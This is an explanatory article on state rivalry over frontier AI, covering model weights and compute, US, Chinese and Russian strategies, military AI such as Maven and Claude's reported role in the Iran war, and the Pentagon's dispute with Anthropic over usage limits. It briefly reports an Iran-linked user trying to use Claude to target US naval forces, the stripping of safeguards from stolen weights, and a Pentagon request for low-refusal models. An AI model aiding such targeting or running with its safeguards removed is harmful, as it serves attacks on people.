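# State competition for advanced AI and the risk of catastrophic misuse by hostile states

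## What is being competed for, and which states are competing?

State competition for advanced artificial intelligence is the rivalry among governments to build, obtain or control the most capable AI systems, and sometimes to keep other governments from having them. The United States and China lead, while Russia, the European Union, Britain, the Gulf monarchies and many others compete with fewer resources. They are competing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write, translate, answer scientific questions, produce software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments expect them to bring wealth and military strength. Governments also fear what an adversary would do with them, which in the worst case would be an attack that kills on a mass scale or shuts down the systems a country depends on.

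### How developers make a frontier model

Developers build an AI model from an enormous collection of text, images, computer code and other material, much of it from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations, describes the steps. Workers first clean and filter the collection. In pre-training, developers then feed billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a web of simple processing units loosely inspired by brain cells, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, staff refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, which takes a great deal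 of skilled labour. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The connection strengths, called the model's weights, are a long list of numbers that holds all the abilities training has produced. GigaChat Ultra, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank, has more than 700 billion parameters, or weights. At one or two bytes each, they would fit on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without needing the data, staff or months of training that went into making it.

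Some developers publish their model's weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. These models are called open-weight. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers can use the model but not download it. The leading American models are closed in this way, while Chinese laboratories have become the main advocates of open weights.

Compute is the field's term for the computing power that AI requires, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. A developer needs it to train a model and then to run the model for its users every day.

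A government that wants frontier AI can therefore go after four different things, and getting one of them does not bring the rest.

| What a state can obtain | What it gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Power to train models and to run them | The know-how, and the electricity to feed the chips |
| Weights | The model itself, to run in secret, alter, or strip of its safeguards | The ability to build a successor |
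| Skilled people | The ability to build the next model | The compute to build it with |
| Access to a finished model | Use of its abilities over the internet | Control: the provider can watch, refuse or cut off the user |

These boundaries are not entirely strict. A customer who only has access to a model can train a cheaper one on its answers, a technique called distillation, and so gain some of the stronger model's abilities.

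Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, add electricity, water and data to the list of scarce inputs, and point out that the scarcest one limits progress, so a country with plenty of chips stalls if it cannot power and cool them. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and they compare it to air power. A country can buy excellent fighter jets abroad, but it depends on the seller if it cannot design and build them itself. Their model is a causal diagram that does not yet include numbers, so it cannot show how much sovereignty is worth paying for. It does show that an adversary can try to reduce each input that a country can increase at home. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as an example.

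### Why AI is not like the bomb

Frontier AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or harmful uses. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find them for a thief to exploit. Many technologies are dual-use, but the two kinds of use are unusually hard to separate in AI. Nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, while bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so a treaty can permit one and forbid the other. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that no such line exists for AI because civilian and military AI are the same technology in different settings, and that restricting only the military side is therefore impossible.

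That claim is too strong if applied to everything that uses AI. Software that steers a drone onto a target is a product in its own right, and several scholars have proposed limits on specific military capabilities of that sort. The claim holds up much better for the underlying general-purpose models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that American defence contractors have formed partnerships with prominent AI companies to build military applications on frontier models.

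Politicians and researchers often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list problems with the comparison. Governments led the development of the bomb, whereas AI is driven by private companies, whose interests may differ from those of their governments. AI also advances so quickly that systems can become outdated while diplomats are still negotiating about them.

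The other major difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a finished AI model is easy to copy. Fujimoto and Benz contrast the heavy infrastructure behind nuclear weapons with AI advances that come out of small laboratories and computing clusters, but a training run on a hundred thousand chips also requires heavy infrastructure. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex plants every time, with models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out. A state that steals a bomb design must still build the bomb, whereas a state that steals a model's weights, or downloads them legally, already has the model.

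*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition overall, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon system. They do accept it for AI in weapons, where something like an arms race may well develop. She also notes that there is little agreement about the danger of AI, whereas governments shared a sense of shock after Hiroshima. She still thinks the nuclear comparison is useful because it supplies concepts and a record of failed policies.

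### The competitors

The United States and China are the two driving forces of frontier AI, according to a Reuters explainer that NDTV carried in September 2026. The American side is mainly companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best-known Chinese models are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.AI's GLM, and the strongest of them trail the leading American models by some months.

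According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing on aspects of AI progress other than who has the most capable model, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The government's "AI Plus" programme reflects those priorities. It aims to spread AI through science, factories, consumer goods, public services and the state's own administration, which can matter more to a government than having the best model. More than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by mid-2026.

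Russia is harder to place. President Vladimir Putin counts it among only three countries able to develop their own models for sensitive work such as government and defence. Dnes.bg's *Руският изкуствен интелект изостава, но имал отлични „традиционни ценности“* (2026) reports a more modest view from Sberbank's deputy chief, Alexander Vedyakhin, who said in an interview that Russian-built sovereign models would at first be slower and in some areas less intelligent than Anthropic's or DeepSeek's, but would respect "traditional values". The bank's head has discussed buying Chinese chips because sanctions block Western ones.

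Russian businesses use a mixture of domestic and foreign models. On Yandex's cloud platform, the company's own models handled 54% of the text that customers processed in the first half of 2026, according to Kommersant's *Восточный ветер в облаках* (2026). Qwen handled 21%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight model 7.5%. Because Yandex owns the platform, these figures probably overstate how widely Russian businesses use Russian models. Russian firms can download Chinese models and run them on machines at home, which makes them appealing in a country that has long been short of compute, according to experts at Moscow's Valdai Club, whose report is summarised in Sputnik's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026). A new law puts domestic models under state control, and Moscow hopes to sell the same arrangement to other governments, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign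 AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026).

Iran and North Korea have no publicly known frontier model. They matter here as users of whatever they can download, rent or steal, and because American officials group them with Russia and China. H. R. McMaster, a former White House national security adviser, spoke to Congress in July 2026 of an "axis of hostile aggressor states" centred on China and Russia, according to IANS's *China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat landscape, US security experts warn* (2026). Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, her testimony to the Senate's intelligence committee as Director of National Intelligence, gave the US intelligence agencies' view of a looser grouping, in which the four countries' cooperation is selective, mostly bilateral and limited by diverging interests. On that account, a model or chip that reaches one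 of them does not automatically reach the others.

Other states want their own AI but have no prospect of leading. Bengio and colleagues' examples of language models include Switzerland's Apertus, Canada's Command A, South Korea's EXAONE and a model from France's Mistral, the EU's most prominent developer. Britain's most famous laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google, and the British government specialises in testing other developers' models. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have capital and cheap energy and want data centres in return. India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asks for fair access to compute and data. Many of these governments worry less about an enemy's AI than about depending on a foreign company that another government could order to cut them off.

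### Who counts as hostile

A hostile state is one that a government regards as an adversary, so the list of hostile states varies by government. American agencies judged in 2025 that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, Dawn reported. In March 2026 Gabbard told senators that China was the most capable competitor in AI. She also said that China, Russia and North Korea see the United States as a potential adversary, and that Iran was in active conflict with it.

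Beijing describes the threat in much the same way as Washington does. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in the magazine of the country's internet regulator. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening, where Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. Some countries and organisations, he wrote, could now mount complex hacking operations quickly and cheaply, which posed serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of having used either model against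 China. Like most American warnings about Chinese AI, his was about a capability in the wrong hands.

Chen's other complaints resemble ones an American official might make about China. He wrote that foreign intelligence agencies were using AI to gather state data and trade secrets, and that careless Chinese users were feeding sensitive material into foreign AI products, according to *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* highlights his warning that countries ahead in AI might invoke national security to impose technology controls and monopolise standards.

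Both sides leave out their own hacking. Martin notes that Chen did not mention China's offensive hacking, which Beijing routinely denies even though Western investigators routinely document it. Gabbard's statement covers what four foreign governments do to American networks but not what American agencies do to theirs.

The two accounts do differ importantly on disinformation. Chen's list began with the danger to "political security", meaning rumours and harmful information that "hostile forces" spread with AI. That category can include a citizen's criticism of the Communist Party as well as foreign propaganda. The American assessment of 2026 did not mention disinformation, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), although the previous year's had accused the Chinese military of planning to use language models for fake news. It therefore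 helps to ask who is giving any warning about hostile AI and what harm they have in mind.

### Competition, espionage and catastrophic misuse

These warnings tend to mix three kinds of conduct. McMaster, for instance, listed AI, quantum computing and bioengineering among the technologies under development "for hostile purposes". Most work on these technologies, in China as in America, is ordinary competition, in which companies and governments build data centres, recruit researchers, subsidise chip factories and sell models abroad. Refusing to sell chips to a rival is also ordinary competition. The rival will resent it, as Chen does, but it is a trade policy that a government adopts openly.

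Espionage and sabotage break the other country's laws. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, and AI laboratories are now among the targets (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Sabotage damages what the rival has, for example through a drone strike on a data centre. States did these things long before AI, and most do some of them to one another in peacetime.

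Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass death, disable systems that a society depends on, or do harm on a similar scale. Very little state wrongdoing is this severe. According to Gabbard, North Korean hackers probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. The money helps fund the regime, and the theft is a serious crime whatever part AI played, but it is far from a catastrophe in this sense.

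The distinction matters because a measure against one of the three may do little about another. Denying a rival chips can slow its industry but does not stop its spies. A state can also do grave harm without winning the commercial competition, because open-weight models lag the best closed ones by less than a year and a government far from the frontier can download them.

Gabbard's agencies expect China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to keep breaking into American critical infrastructure, partly to gather intelligence and partly to "create options for future disruption". An intruder in a power grid's control system may be spying or preparing to shut the grid down, and the two can look the same from the outside until the power fails.

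## What do governments expect to gain from advanced AI?

Governments hope advanced AI will bring wealth and military strength, and there is now some evidence on whether it does. Some strategists, mostly in the United States, also expect it to give one state a lead so large that that state could impose its will on every rival, but this expectation still rests mostly on argument.

### Growth, supply chains and exports

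One gain governments expect from AI is higher productivity. Economists call AI a general-purpose technology because, like electricity, it has uses in nearly every industry. If it lets workers in all those industries produce more, the whole economy grows, and so does the tax revenue that pays for schools and armies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, cites studies in which AI raised the output of marketing staff by 50%, software developers by 26% and customer-support agents by 14% to 15%. AI helped less with tasks that need deeper reasoning, and the evidence for whole economies is still early and mixed. Much of this research also predates the models of late 2026, so governments that expect economy-wide gains are extrapolating from single tasks and from weaker models.

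Control of supply chains is a more defensive aim. Governments pay for domestic production, even when imports would be cheaper or better, because they fear losing a foreign supplier. In September 2026 a Chinese official body announced that the country had put into use its first domestically made cluster of 100,000 AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

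Exports bring in money, and they bring influence because customers build their own products on the supplier's. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote sales of complete American packages of chips, models and applications to friendly countries. Chinese companies more often give their models away. According to an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times, and other developers have derived over 180,000 models from them. Alibaba earns nothing from a download, but it hopes that users will rent its cloud servers. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, gets roughly 70% of its revenue from customers abroad. Beijing's own gain is less clear when a foreign start-up builds on Qwen, since the start-up can keep running its copy whatever Beijing does.

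### Does the gain go to the inventor or the adopter?

Politicians usually talk as if the gain goes to the country that invents the best AI first. The established "leading sectors" theory supports them. It holds that great powers rise by dominating a few fast-growing new industries, where the first country in takes most of the profits. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) contrasts this theory with the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a great power's rise depends on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy, a process called diffusion.

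Ding's main evidence is historical. Cotton textiles were the spectacular new industry of Britain's Industrial Revolution, but Ding told Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that Britain outpaced France and the Netherlands because iron machinery and mechanisation spread gradually through its whole economy. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its factories. The countries that did well in these cases had schools and training systems that taught many people to apply the new technology, a point Ding stressed to Wang (2025) in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*. On this account, a government worried about AI should care about its technical colleges at least as much as its top laboratories.

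An estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, cited by Stanford HAI, supports the same conclusion. He found that innovators have historically captured only about 3% of the total social return on major technologies. If AI follows this pattern, nearly all of the benefit will go to users, who can live anywhere. But Ding has only a few industrial revolutions to draw on. AI also differs from earlier technologies because the owner of a closed model can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a foreign inventor of the electric motor could not switch off the motors it had already sold.

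Under the leading-sectors theory, governments should watch investment, and the United States is far ahead there. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. That understates the Chinese effort, because state-run funds had put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Chinese funding is also rising quickly. *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, puts it at about 250 billion yuan, or roughly $35 billion, in the first half of 2026, which was 182% of the total for all of 2025. Those figures imply about $19 billion for 2025, about 50% more than Stanford HAI's number, so the two counts evidently include different things. American technology firms have committed more than $500 billion a year in capital spending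 for 2025 to 2027, according to the Cipher Brief essay.

The United States and China are much closer in AI adoption, though the measures conflict. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 31.3% of working-age Americans used a generative AI product in the first quarter of the year. The figure for China was 16.4%, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The American share reached 33.0% in the second quarter, only the 21st highest in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). But Microsoft relies mainly on data from its own products and lacks consolidated data for China. China's official count is more than 700 million users by the end of June 2026, over half the population, and American survey data put adoption at 53% of adults within three years of ChatGPT's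 release. By these two counts, the countries are about level.

Neither count quite measures what Ding means. In the Chinese survey, 76% of users said they asked AI questions, which is a much smaller change than reorganising a factory around it. Industrial use is harder to track. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, but many robots use little AI. In a 2025 survey of companies worldwide, 88% used AI for something, but in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% used AI agents at scale.

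Specialists disagree about whether China or the United States spreads technology better. Ding thinks China does much worse at this than most people assume, according to Lawfare, and he told The Wire China that the United States does it better. The Cipher Brief essayist thinks China is probably ahead, citing its low prices, its speed to market and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has more than 100 million daily users. Ding made these judgements in 2023 and 2024, before the recent surge in Chinese use of AI. The essayist's evidence shows that AI is popular in China, but not that it has made Chinese firms more productive.

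### What armed forces use AI for

Military planners want AI chiefly because it saves time and people. Intelligence analysis is the clearest example, since armed forces collect far more data than people can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a commercial satellite company's 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out vehicles, buildings and people in such footage for analysts to check. But in Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time.

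The project's main product, the Maven Smart System, now also covers targeting and planning. The system, built by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted messages and other data on one map. The version used in the Middle East drew on 179 sources in 2024. An officer can select a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a highly regarded targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff.

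The use of AI in logistics gets less attention, though logistics makes up much of war. When Maven recommends a weapon for a strike, it accounts for how many of each type remain in stock, according to Guardian reporting summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. China's army is using DeepSeek's models in its work to modernise its healthcare system, according to American analysts cited by The Cipher Brief.

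Governments hope advanced AI will overcome a shortage of experts in cyber operations. Breaking into a well-defended network means finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it and moving from machine to machine without tripping an alarm. Few people can do all of that well. A model that can would let a state run many operations at once. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws and fix them, so an attacker's advantage depends partly on how fast the victim installs the fixes.

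Drones need a different kind of AI. A pilot usually steers a small drone by radio, and an enemy who jams the signal brings it down, so armies want drones that can find their own way to a target. The largest models cannot help much because they run in data centres. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, for instance, so it cannot build them into weapons. Smaller systems can run on board, but Ukrainian manufacturers, who have more experience than most, are wary of them. One told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

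### "Intelligentised" warfare and "decision superiority"

The Chinese military calls war fought with AI "intelligentised" warfare. The term comes from a scheme that divides military modernisation into stages. Mechanised forces fight with engines and armour, informatised forces link their weapons and sensors through networks, and intelligentised forces hand much of the sensing, deciding and steering to AI. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Chinese military writers expect the side with the faster algorithms to win, often by sending swarms of cheap unmanned weapons that coordinate among themselves. According to the Cipher Brief's report, Beijing is writing swarms into its doctrine and bringing in civilian AI firms to help modernise its forces. However, China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders cannot study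 how well the theory works in practice.

The American term is "decision superiority", which the Pentagon defined in a planning document in 2000 as better decisions, carried out faster than an opponent can react. Officials now often say "decision advantage". Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg used that phrase in March 2026 when he made the Maven Smart System a permanent programme. He also called for AI-enabled decisions to become the cornerstone of military command. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a strategy whose premise was that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly.

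Chinese and American planners both assume that the side that decides faster wins. The war in Iran has tested this assumption.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the US military had used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's software, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic would not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in any specific operation, according to Fox News' *US troops blasted through steel doors 'like it was like papier-mache'* (2026). No one has said publicly what Claude did. It may have planned part of the raid or only summarised documents.

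The evidence for Iran is better. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said on record that his staff were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a company conference about Maven's role in choosing targets and weapons. Neither man is quoted as naming Claude. But Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor, and Anthropic's was the only model of its kind in Maven at the time.

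Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven rely mostly on anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was used for intelligence assessment, target identification and battle simulation (Olson, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, 2026). The Washington Post had two sources for the claim that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, but only one for the claim that they cut weeks of planning to near-real time, according to a summary in Anews, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude is one part of a much larger system. Other software spots the tanks and launchers, while a language model is useful for answering an officer's questions and finding patterns across thousands of detections.

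Anthropic reported that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026).

An Air Force general credited AI with cutting the time it took to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), written by a serving Air Force officer. Speed may also have contributed to a disaster on the first day of the war, when an American missile destroyed a girls' school in the town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 170, most of them children. According to a preliminary military assessment, American maps still showed the building as part of a neighbouring base. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely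 to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes later reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings. These accounts may all be partly true, since a fast system can lead to a strike based on an old human mistake before anyone questions it.

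Nine months on, the United States has not won. Iran still strikes American forces, and few ship operators risk sending tankers through the Strait of Hormuz. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that he had mostly run out of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven found targets quickly, as its designers intended, but it was not designed to judge whether hitting them would make Iran give in.

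### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

Believers in a decisive lead expect AI much more powerful than Maven. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument that now circulates in national-security circles is roughly that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, the country that has it will run thousands of copies day and night. Its models will improve faster, and the better models will speed up the research again, so a rival a few months behind will fall further behind. On this account, the leader then uses its AI to break into enemy networks, design weapons and track enemy forces, until no one can resist it.

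The claim that AI will speed up AI research has the most support. According to CSIS, many technology companies say that AI agents already do most of their software development under the supervision of engineers. It is unclear how far the acceleration can go. Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and Clancy and Naugle expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then slower as one input after another runs short. This curve is a hypothesis, but a country would have to avoid the slowdown for a long time to leave all others behind.

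A small lead in AI could matter a great deal, but only if AI speeds up research by a large factor and the rival cannot shorten the delay. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI starts to make research go ten times faster. In the next six months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. Its rival then gets the same speedup, and the gap stops growing. The rival is still only six months behind, but its models are behind by what used to be five years of progress.

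Rivals have usually managed to shorten the leader's advantage. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones in 2026 run from two or three months to about seven, despite American limits on chip sales. One security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China also has models it does not release, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies had penetrated the wartime American bomb project and concluded that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would leave rival AI teams close behind. However, if AI research became ten times faster, stolen ideas would become outdated ten times sooner, and a thief would have to steal continually to keep up.

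The claim that better AI would bring military dominance is the weakest part of the argument. Armies take years to absorb new tools. The Pentagon can take more than a year to approve a single AI vendor and model, and it made Maven a permanent programme only nine years after the project began. Proponents answer that very capable AI would shorten these delays by writing the software and training the staff. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which need no new equipment, but less so for submarines and missiles, which people have to build and test. In the Iran war, the United States had an enormous technological advantage over a middle-sized country without nuclear weapons and could not make it submit. The war is an imperfect guide, though, because the AI of early 2026 was far weaker than what proponents imagine.

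The task is far harder against a nuclear-armed rival. To impose its will on China or Russia, the leading state would have to be confident of destroying, disabling or intercepting almost every warhead at once, including those on submarines at sea and mobile launchers on land. AI might help by sifting sensor data for submarines or breaking into command networks. But no government could rehearse the whole attack, and if it failed even slightly, the leading state would lose cities. The rival would also have time to respond by building more missiles, hiding them better or sabotaging the leading state's data centres before the lead became decisive.

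The United States held a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon from 1945 until the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. In those years Moscow still rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology, which it saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and was unwilling to use them to get its way.

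## How do governments get AI from their own companies?

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, so a government that wants it for its armed forces must buy it, compel a company to supply it, or steer the industry towards its needs. The United States mostly buys, though in early 2026 it also threatened to compel supply. China steers its industry more, but its army also buys through public tenders. Most other governments have no frontier AI company at home.

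### The contracts of July 2025

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million over two years, to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". The public learned little more until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract papers. The Intercept obtained the papers by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials had blacked out much of the text.

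The papers describe an arrangement closer to a partnership than a software sale. The companies must give the Pentagon access to their best models, brief it on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. The Pentagon may in turn share test data and brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faces. Google agreed to tell officials how America's adversaries use AI. Staff from all four firms are to join tabletop exercises that simulate a crisis.

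The firms also promised to forecast the risks of future models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". The people training an unreleased model know it best, but they also have a product to sell. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should make the forecasts.

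At this stage the Pentagon still accepted limits on how it could use the models. The fullest account of those limits and the dispute that followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its rules for the public and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations. But they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these bans technically or see what the military asked Claude to do. The Pentagon knew about the bans, and gave the company a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

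### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", his AI strategy told officials to put "any lawful use" into those contracts.

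The Pentagon also wanted follow-up agreements that would put all four companies' models on its classified networks, where until then it had relied on Claude. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the military, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

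He paired the deadline with two threats. One was to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. The other was to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin later remarked that the threats are inconsistent, since one treats a company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

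Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that had built them into their work, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and forbade any company that does business with the military to have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented.

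### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI took the business, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal with the Pentagon only hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand (Fortune, 2026). He called it "definitely rushed". Critics said it left room for mass domestic surveillance, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on further protections (Axios, *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, 2026).

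OpenAI says that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. As written, these limits are at least as strict as those Anthropic had asked for. The Intercept reads the wording as still permitting whatever the government considers legal, in which case the limits add little to existing law. Outsiders cannot tell whether that reading is right, because officials blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The contract documents show that OpenAI will place its engineers in military units, including the commands that run operations abroad.

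The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found a clause calling for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, retracted that hours later, and eventually said that it was not final. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon then removed it. Neither has released the final text. The evidence shows that the Pentagon wanted such models, but not that OpenAI agreed to provide them. The request is not sinister in itself, since an army has little use for a model that won't discuss explosives. The more important question is how far refusals should fall, which nobody outside the deal knows.

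By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements for classified work with SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google and the start-up Reflection AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX was included because it had merged with xAI, and that Reflection had not yet announced a commercial product. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August.

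The government's greatest strength in these negotiations is the number of sellers. One company can withhold its own model, but it cannot deprive the military of frontier AI while its competitors are willing to sell. A refusal would carry more weight if several leading firms made it together, or if the firm refusing were far ahead. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but their employers signed agreements with the military.

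### Who should decide?

The government's main argument is about who controls the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how the military fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, grants that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier selling the military a system it comes to depend on and then keeping control over lawful uses of that system.

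Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, told the court that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans, which no commander under attack could do. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

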